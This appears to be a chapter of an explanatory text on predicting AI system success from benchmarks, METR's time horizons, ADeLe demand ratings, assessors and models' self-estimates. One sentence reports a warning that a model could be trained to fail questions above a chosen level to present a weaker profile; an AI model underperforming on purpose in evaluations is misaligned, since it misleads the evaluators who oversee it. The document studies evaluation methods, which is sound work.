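A few questions can predict so many averages because systems that do well on one task in WILD tend to do well on the others. Krumdick and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind many scores, and found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance. Psychologists call this a *general factor*, and it also helps explain why a plain average of eleven benchmarks predicted the twelfth so well in Zhu's study.

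The strength of a general factor depends on which systems are in the pool. WILD ranges from language models with half a billion parameters to large commercial ones, and the large ones do better on nearly everything. Suppose a system's score on each of two tasks is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that task, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the general part has a standard deviation of 15 points across a mixed pool, the two scores correlate at 0.9. Among leading systems, where the general part may have a standard deviation of only 3 points, they correlate at 0.26. The general factor is therefore much less useful to a buyer choosing between leading systems than the 70% figure suggests.

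The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one ability score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167, so a company choosing a coding assistant by overall score would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

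Estimated difficulties also depend on the pool of systems used to estimate them. If most of those systems fail long multiplications because they answer without working them out, those questions will appear very hard. A reasoning model that writes out each step may get them right but still fail questions rated easier. No single ability value fits such a system, and predictions based on the old difficulties will be wrong for both kinds of question. Researchers therefore need to keep adding new systems to the pool and re-estimating the difficulties.

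Krumdick and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Madaan and others on the limits of psychometric techniques for more efficient evaluation. They also criticize studies that use a subset of a benchmark to predict the average score on the whole benchmark, subset included. The error in such a study necessarily reaches zero once the method has seen every question, so the study makes methods look more accurate than they would be on new questions. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this circularity by withholding the scored instances from the prediction method, but those instances still came from established benchmarks that other systems had answered.

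### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a way to measure a task's difficulty by how long humans take to do it, which doesn't require other systems' answers. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time rather than the system's own, at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success.

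METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has each AI system attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

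p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The time horizon is *h*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with one ability, ln *h*, and a difficulty of ln *t*. Each system has its own slope, whereas in the two-parameter model each instance does.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. According to METR, its 80% horizon was roughly 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. For a task that takes a person three hours, ln 12 − ln 3 is 1.39. Multiplying this by the slope gives 0.83, so the predicted chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.83)), or 70%. The prediction needs only a time estimate for the task, so it can be made for tasks that no AI system has tried.

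The horizon estimate is much less certain than the single figure suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With the same slope, the chance of success on a three-hour task would be 58% at the low end of that interval and 86% at the high end. As in adaptive testing, the tasks that reveal the most about a system's horizon are those on which it succeeds about half the time. The interval is wide because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) were eight hours or longer. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this criticism, and METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

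METR responded with longer tasks and published new results on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

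### How well human time predicts success

A time horizon predicts a system's average success on tasks of a given length better than its result on any one of them. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Predicting a 50% chance of success for every attempt would give a Brier score of 0.25. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, someone who knew which third each task belonged to could score 0.08. Most of its failures on these tasks therefore follow a pattern that isn't explained by how long the tasks take people.

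Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found similar consistency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded independently, with a probability predicted from how long the task takes humans.

They also tested the assumption in METR's formula that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, by letting the data determine the shape of the curve. Difficulty rose roughly as assumed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their two alternative models predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line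 did, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves were almost the same for the strongest systems.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This is a serious problem for using the chart to measure how fast AI is improving. It matters less for predicting success, because a curved relationship between time and difficulty can predict as well as a straight one. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time, and their rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a sound measure of ability on METR's tasks even where its conversion to minutes and hours is poor.

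The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the horizon estimated for a single model. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The post also objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from only 14 tasks.

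METR responded to such concerns in March 2026 by testing other curves. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the published intervals, but this is a weak defence because the intervals are so wide. Giving every system the same slope produced the best predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. For example, excluding the small share of tasks that are public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven.

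Human times are imprecise too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on such guesses. A task guessed to take three hours could easily have a true length anywhere from 45 minutes to 12 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's predicted chance of success would then range from 84% to 50%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any one system's horizon.

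Outside software, the time a task takes a person may hardly predict whether an AI system will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a weak link between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found the same for a broad range of paid work. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A judgment task and a coding task that take a person equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, so a time horizon measured on code is a poor predictor of success on the judgment task.

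## Rating what each question demands

METR rates a task's difficulty only by how long the task takes a person. A fuller description would also rate how much reasoning, knowledge or understanding of other people the task requires. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026. Their method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), gives each question 18 ratings.

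ADeLe rates a question from its text, so unlike an item response model, it doesn't need other systems' answers to that question. An office could rate customer emails as they arrive and predict which ones its system will answer correctly. A system's ability estimates also depend only on its own results, so they stay the same when new systems appear.

### Eighteen scales

Each scale measures a *demand*, which is how much of one ability or kind of knowledge an instance requires.

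| Group | What the scales rate |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11 scales) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5 scales) | Natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday knowledge |
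| Other sources of difficulty (2 scales) | How unfamiliar the question is, and how long it takes |

Each scale has a *rubric* that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. On the attention scale, asking whether Madrid is the capital of Spain is level 0, because there is nothing to search for. Finding the only blue car in a car park full of red ones is level 1. The same question can have very different levels on different scales. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

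The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues based the rule of thumb on education statistics and their own judgment, not on people's answers to the questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses the same rubrics to estimate what share of the world's population would answer a question correctly.

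### A language model as the rater

Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each scale, the model received the rubric and one question, reasoned step by step, and chose a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check these ratings, five people rated 900 instances, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each instance. They then discussed every instance on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

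r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance expected from random ratings)

Researchers usually consider an agreement value above 0.7 good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression. On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of slightly less than one level. That gap is small, but one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer. All five human raters also helped write the paper, so people outside the project might read the rubrics differently.

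GPT-4o rated instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, covering subjects such as chemistry, law, olympiad mathematics and reasoning about dates. Zhou and colleagues chose questions with a clear right answer from benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%. They removed instances that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly labelled. They also dropped about 12% of the remaining instances because two language models did not clearly agree on whether an answer was correct.

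That left 16,108 instances, about a third of them from MMLU-Pro, according to the task list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The cleaning removed much of the grading error that makes outcomes look random. Prediction is therefore likely to be harder in an office, where people can't discard ambiguous emails.

### From success curves to abilities

To estimate one of a system's abilities, such as its knowledge of natural science, the method works through the levels of that scale:

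1. Take the instances rated at level *l* for natural science, and keep only those with no higher rating on any other scale.
2. Calculate the share of these instances that the system solved.
3. Repeat this for each level, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results.
4. Read off the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's ability.

For example, the first step excludes an instance at level 2 for science and level 5 for logic, since a system that fails it probably fails because of the logic.

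Zhou and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For natural science, 3,785 instances pass the first step, and the model solved 62% of them. Its curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the ability estimate. If each of the 699 level-5 instances were included 500 times, they would make up 99% of the test, and the model's accuracy would fall below 40%. The ability estimate would still be 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level and not on how many instances the level contains.

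This example shows why an ability can carry over to a test with a different mix of difficulty, but not whether it would carry over to new questions, because the harder test only reuses old ones. A new set of level-5 science questions could be easier or harder for the model than the original 699.

The estimate for one ability can depend on a system's other abilities. An instance at level 4 for both science and logic counts towards both curves, so a mistake in logic can lower the estimate for science. Many demands rise together in these benchmarks, and two pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8.

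The fitting procedure adds an artificial point at level 20, where every system is assumed to fail, and gives that point half of the total weight. If a strong system still solves most level-5 instances, its curve crosses 50% somewhere above level 5, where the test has no separate levels, so the assumed failure at level 20 helps determine its estimated ability.

Zhou and colleagues used the method to profile the abilities of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better on logic and mathematics, as one would expect, but also on identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is tentative because it comes from only about 300 instances.

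The profiles also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, notes that the same model can score above 90% on easy reasoning tests and below 15% on hard ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides are partly right, because their tests require different levels of the same abilities.

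### Long, unfamiliar and guessable questions

Combining many easy steps into one question makes it harder to answer correctly, even if no step requires harder thinking. Suppose a system adds two numbers correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a question consists of ten additions and counts as solved only when all ten are right, the system's success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 additions, it is about 37%. Someone who saw only the 37% score might conclude that the system is bad at arithmetic.

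Zhou and colleagues call this *amalgamation*, and they rate *volume* to detect it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so going from ten additions to 100 raises it about as much as going from one to ten. The quantitative rating stays the same because no single addition has become harder. An instance with 100 additions might then be at level 1 for quantitative reasoning and level 3 for volume. The first step of the procedure would exclude it from the estimate of quantitative ability at level 1, so the bundling would not lower that estimate.

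The distinction also matters to users. They can break a bundled job into small pieces and check each one, but this won't help if a single step is beyond the system's ability.

A 2026 summary by the ADeLe Team compares volume to METR's time horizon. METR mostly timed people doing the tasks, while GPT-4o estimates volume from the question's text. The team argues that a single measure of this kind predicts much less than a full set of demands.

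*Atypicality* is a rating of how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in earlier tests. A low rating suggests possible contamination, because a system may solve a familiar question from memory. But GPT-4o assigns the rating from the question alone, without searching any training data, so the rating doesn't show whether a particular system has seen the question.

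The last rating, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. It lets a predictor allow for guessing on each question, whereas the correction for guessing adjusts a whole test score.

A predictor that used only these three ratings reached an AUROC of 0.74 on new instances from familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for all 19 ratings. Length, familiarity and guessability therefore predict success on these benchmarks fairly well, even though the benchmarks weren't designed to test them. Leaving out the three ratings lowered the AUROC only to 0.83, because the other 16 contain much of the same information. For instance, questions that take longer also tend to require more reasoning.

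### What the benchmarks measured

The ratings also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it tests. Zhou and colleagues look for *sensitivity*, which means the questions require a good range of levels of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and *specificity*, which means they require little of any other ability.

Many of the 20 benchmarks either tested abilities they weren't meant to test or covered too narrow a range of demand levels. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also place considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could come from a lack of knowledge or poor reading. TimeQA, TempReason and TimeDial, which test reasoning about time, lack sensitivity because their questions cover a narrow range of levels. If nearly all the questions are below the limit of a system's ability, or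 nearly all are above it, the test can't show where that limit is. Most benchmarks didn't require any spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

The ADeLe Team published a chart that compares the abilities 14 of the benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they do measure. Each percentage matches the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, followed by the olympiad benchmark Omni-Math at 33%. Nine of the 14 scored zero.

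A benchmark with a zero may still be useful for predicting results on similar questions. The figures also depend on how the researchers matched each benchmark's stated aim to the 18 scales. No scale covers reasoning about time, for example, so they had to decide which scales best represented it.

### Predicting the results of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest* for each of the 15 models to predict whether the model would succeed on a given instance, using only the instance's 19 ratings. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which checks a series of conditions, such as whether the logic rating is above 3. Each tree learns from past results which ratings go with success, and the forest averages the trees' predictions.

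They compared this with two predictors that use the question's wording. One was also a random forest, but its input was an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes the question's words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model they trained further to predict success from the full text. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each of the 15 models, while the forest based on ratings took four seconds on a laptop processor.

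The researchers tested the predictors in three ways. The easiest test used new instances of tasks seen in training. Of the other two, one used tasks withheld from training and the other used whole benchmarks withheld from training.

| | Ratings | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
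| Calibration error, familiar tasks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Calibration error, new benchmarks | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted success about as well as the fine-tuned model but with better calibration. On new benchmarks, they were clearly better on both measures. A predictor that reads the wording can learn clues that work only for one benchmark, such as a recurring phrase in its hardest questions, while a high logic rating should mean much the same in any benchmark.

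The Nature version's results for individual models are almost the same as the preprint's. On familiar tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for the old model Davinci-002 to 0.88 for GPT-4o. Microsoft reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy, but this figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions.

An AUROC of 0.81 on new tasks also doesn't mean that a predictor can identify which instances within one task will fail. System D from the reweighting example solves 95% of easy instances and 40% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, a predictor based only on whether an instance is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.81, even though it gives every hard instance the same probability. The 63 tasks in ADeLe vary widely in difficulty, so part of the reported AUROC must come from differences in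 difficulty between tasks. An office whose emails are all of one kind should expect a lower AUROC.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict success from the ability profile alone, without training a forest, but averaging across abilities can make failure look too unlikely. In a simplified example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an instance demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system falls two levels short on the second ability, so it should fail. Applying the one-parameter formula to each ability separately gives chances of success of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their geometric mean, one of the averages the researchers tried, is 52%, because the three high chances offset the low one. Multiplying the four chances would give 7%.

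The best formula of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the battery, but its calibration error was 0.11. A profile can therefore help a user rank jobs by risk, but its probabilities are too unreliable for deciding how many to check.

### Why reasoning models are harder to predict on new benchmarks

Predictions for reasoning models were much worse on new benchmarks than on new tasks. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.81 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Across the six reasoning models, the drop was between 0.05 and 0.12.

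Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons for the lower AUROC on new benchmarks. Some benchmarks, such as ChemLLMBench with its chemistry problems, have combinations of demands that are rare elsewhere, so withholding one leaves the forest with little similar data to learn from. Also, too few questions were hard enough for the strongest models to fail. Since o1 solved 84% of the instances, the forest had only about 2,500 failures to learn from, and fewer when the withheld benchmark contained many of them.

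However, a shortage of failures can't be the whole explanation. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved only 56% of the instances, and its AUROC still fell by 0.11. Llama 3.2 90B, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 65%, and its AUROC fell by 0.03. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that reasoning models avoid many of the errors that general demands such as logic would predict, and that their remaining errors have more to do with a benchmark's particular subject or format.

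The predictions for o1 were still well calibrated on new benchmarks, with a calibration error of 0.015. They would give an office a good estimate of how many answers would be wrong, but would be less useful for identifying which ones. For current users, this is the most important result, because most of today's strongest systems are reasoning models like o1.

### Limits of the method

The newest of the 15 models date from January 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The battery may be too easy for them. After the first step of the procedure, the battery has only 51 level-5 instances for quantitative reasoning, compared with 699 for natural science. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that would split level 5 and above into levels 5 to 10, leaving the lower levels unchanged.

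Version 1.0 also covers only text, so it can't rate how hard the handwriting on a scanned invoice is to read. It excludes tasks in which an agent acts over many steps. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's secondary authors, notes that systems that can do advanced mathematics may struggle with long games such as Pokémon. A set of single questions provides little evidence about such failures.

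The ratings depend on GPT-4o, which may misjudge questions it can't solve. If evaluators switched to a newer model that rated questions half a level higher, every system's ability would appear to rise. They would have to re-rate the old questions before comparing new profiles with old ones.

GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the most predictable. Its ratings might partly reflect which questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong, rather than what the questions demand of any system, and this would make its own results easier to predict. The effect seems small, because the AUROC for Llama 3.1 405B was almost as high, at 0.87.

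Good predictions don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to 18 real abilities. With only six of the 19 ratings, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, close to its results with all 19. The ADeLe Team considers the initial choice of scales less important than testing how well they predict. Using fewer scales could save money for an evaluator who only wants predictions, but it would give less detail about why a system failed.

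Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could use the public rubrics to train a model to fail questions above a chosen level, giving it a believable profile of a weaker system.

### Choosing questions and rating behaviour

Other researchers have used the scales to reduce the amount of testing needed. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that represents a larger benchmark. Unlike an adaptive test, this approach could work for a benchmark that no system has been tested on yet.

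A system that is able to succeed can still fail because of how it tends to behave. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) extended the method to these tendencies, which they call *propensities*. More ability is always better, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency.

Suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The best choice on average is the second, which is worth $15. A system that is too cautious will take the $10, and one that is too reckless will go for the $500. Each instance therefore has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for the tendency θ, and the chance of success is

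p = A × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − l))) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(u − θ)))

The curve peaks midway between the limits, where the factor A raises it to 1, and α sets how steeply it falls on either side. The chance is about 50% at each limit. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being outgoing, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed 12 models to show each tendency to different degrees, and the measured levels usually tracked the instructed levels closely.

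They then added ratings for these tendencies to the 18 demands and trained random forests to predict success. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the rating for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by about 0.02. On six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery, adding ratings for three tendencies made no significant difference when the forest had trained on the same benchmarks. When the forest had not trained on the benchmark, the ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models.

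That gain is small, but it comes where ADeLe's predictions are weakest. The forests used ratings of the questions, not the models' measured tendencies, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's tendency score would help predict its failures. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more for agents, but left agents for later work. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides 28 rubrics for tendencies, with sets of test questions. Both papers extend ADeLe and share authors with it, so neither tests the method independently.

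## Predicting success on a single question before it is asked

ADeLe's random forests are *assessors*, separate models that predict a system's success. Other assessors use simpler descriptions of the question, such as its length or the words in it. A user without an assessor can ask the system how likely it is to succeed, or make their own guess.

### How to build an assessor

An office could build an assessor for a system that answers customer emails as follows:

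1. Collect the system's replies to a few thousand past emails, and score each reply as right (1) or wrong (0).
2. Describe each email with features that a program can compute from its text, such as word counts or an embedding.
3. Split the emails at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Train several classifiers on the training set to predict the scores from the features.
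5. Keep the classifier that predicts best on the validation set.
6. Measure its AUROC and calibration on the test set, which played no part in the earlier steps.

One simple classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get the log-odds of success:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

An assessor predicting System A's results on invoices, for example, could set x₁ to 1 for a handwritten invoice and 0 for a printed one. If w₀ is 3 and w₁ is −6, it would predict a 95% chance of success on printed invoices and a 5% chance on handwritten ones. Embeddings provide many more features. *100 instances is all you need* used embeddings with 3,072 numbers per question, though the predictions stopped improving after the first 1,024. Cutting the training set from about 21,000 instances to 3,000 also made little difference on familiar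 tasks.

A language model can also serve as the classifier. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives it a question and the name of another model, and has it predict, yes or no, whether that model will answer correctly.

The correct answers are needed only in the first step, to score past work. They can't be among the features, because an office that already knew the right reply to a new email wouldn't need the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues also bar assessors from using the system's own answer. This avoids running the system on instances where it will predictably fail, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. This restriction also separates assessors from *verifiers*, which check an answer after the system has given it.

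### Accuracy-rejection curves

The office could let the system answer the emails that the assessor rates safe and pass the rest to a clerk. An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows how well this would work. For every threshold, it plots the share of instances rejected against the system's accuracy on the remaining ones. The table lists ten test emails in order of their predicted chance of success.

| Email | Predicted chance of success | Outcome | Accuracy on this email and all those above it |
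|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Right | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | Right | 100% |
| 3 | 85% | Right | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | Right | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | Wrong | 80% |
| 6 | 65% | Right | 83% |
| 7 | 55% | Right | 86% |
| 8 | 40% | Wrong | 75% |
| 9 | 30% | Right | 78% |
| 10 | 15% | Wrong | 70% |

If the office accepts all ten emails, the system's accuracy is 70%. If it can tolerate errors in up to 20% of the automatic replies, it can accept the first seven emails. If it can tolerate errors in up to 10%, it can accept only four. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the accepted share the *predictably valid region*, which here is 70% at the looser tolerance and 40% at the stricter one.

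The area under the curve combines all the tolerances into one number. Averaging the ten accuracies in the table gives an area of about 0.87. An assessor that ranked the emails at random would average 0.70, and a perfect one would reach only 0.94, because the system's three errors lower the area even when the ranking is perfect. The area therefore increases with both accuracy and predictability, and a system that always fails has an area of zero.

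Ten emails are far too few for choosing a threshold. Four right answers out of four have a 95% Wilson interval of 51% to 100%. The office would need about 35 accepted emails with no errors for the interval to exclude accuracies below 90%. It should also check the threshold on new emails, because the threshold that performs best on one set usually does so partly by luck.

### What PredictaBoard found

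Pacchiardi and colleagues used these measures in their PredictaBoard benchmark to test assessors for 41 language models, three of them versions of GPT-4o and the rest open models. For each model, they combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of a model and an assessor.

On new MMLU-Pro questions, most assessors did little better than guessing, and some did worse. Only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of the questions at a required accuracy of 80%, but that share fell sharply at 90% and was close to zero for every assessor above 95%.

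An AUROC of 0.7 makes such a drop likely. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, about the accuracy of the best model in PredictaBoard, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The accepted share then depends on the AUROC as follows:

| Required accuracy | Accepted share with an AUROC of 0.70 | Accepted share with an AUROC of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
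| 80% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 24% | 65% |
| 95% | 3% | 39% |

ADeLe's random forests averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, partly because the tasks differed in difficulty. PredictaBoard's assessors had to tell apart questions within a single benchmark, which is closer to what an office faces when its emails are all of one kind.

The weakest models were the hardest to predict. No assessor for them had a better rescaled Brier score than always predicting the model's average. This could be because weak models guess on many multiple-choice questions, and a question's text doesn't show whether a guess will be correct.

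Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the largest errors one of the best assessors made when predicting GPT-4o's results. The questions it wrongly expected GPT-4o to answer correctly were short and often looked straightforward. The ones it wrongly expected GPT-4o to fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered a long question about a shop owner who took cash to Canada without reporting it, though the assessor had given it a 35% chance of doing so. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT-4o, since the estimates seem reasonable. But the assessor may also have relied too heavily on length and subject, which are easier to detect from an embedding than the difficulty of the reasoning.

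On BIG-Bench Hard, where predictions were worse overall, the best pairs of model and assessor differed from those on MMLU-Pro. A company that picks a pair based on one benchmark may therefore find that another pair works better on its own tasks.

### Predicting a new model from 100 answers

Companies replace their models often, and each new model needs its own assessor. *100 instances is all you need* tried to avoid collecting thousands of answers from every new model. It trained a single *generic assessor* on the results of many older models. The assessor took as input a description of the question and the model's results on about 100 fixed reference questions. To predict a new model's success, a user only had to run that model on the reference questions.

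The larger of the experiment's two question collections had 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets, with results from 14 OpenAI models. The assessor was trained on results from models up to GPT-3.5 and then predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4. On new questions from familiar datasets, it did only slightly worse than assessors trained on more than 20,000 answers from the version being predicted. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

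The predictions were much weaker when the test questions came from a kind of task missing from the training data, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. No method was consistently best, and in at least one case the AUROC fell below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The paper concluded that language models may be inherently hard to predict, though better features might help.

ADeLe's later results support the second explanation, because for the same models and questions, demand ratings predicted success on new benchmarks far better than embeddings did. Much of the apparent randomness therefore came from how the assessor described the questions.

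### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it can answer a question would take fewer resources. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict this. They ran a model many times on each question and recorded which answers were right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to give the probability of a right answer from the question alone. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, the predictions were satisfactory on familiar tasks but poor on new ones, the same weakness that assessors have. Kadavath and colleagues had hoped for large gains on new tasks when models stated their confidence in words, but did not see them.

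Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models without such training. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception. The more capable ones overestimated their success rate less and were better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although most still scored lower on this second ability, measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

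Overconfidence can be expensive even when the ranking is good. Suppose the office in the ten-email example earns €1 for a right reply and loses €3 for a wrong one. It should accept only emails with a chance of success above 75%. With the probabilities in the table, it would accept four emails and earn €4. An overconfident predictor might rank the emails in the same order but give them all probabilities between 80% and 99%. Its AUROC would still be 0.81, but the office would accept all ten emails and lose €2.

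Barkan and colleagues tested models in a similar situation. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, the model saw the result.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about $0 per contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It became more cautious but no better at predicting which tasks it could solve. All the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so their poor decisions came mainly from overconfidence.

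These results may not hold for current systems as people normally use them. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off reasoning in the newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the models could otherwise solve the whole task before giving their estimates. The researchers also tracked confidence during longer coding tasks, where reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models.

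### Predicting a judge's grade

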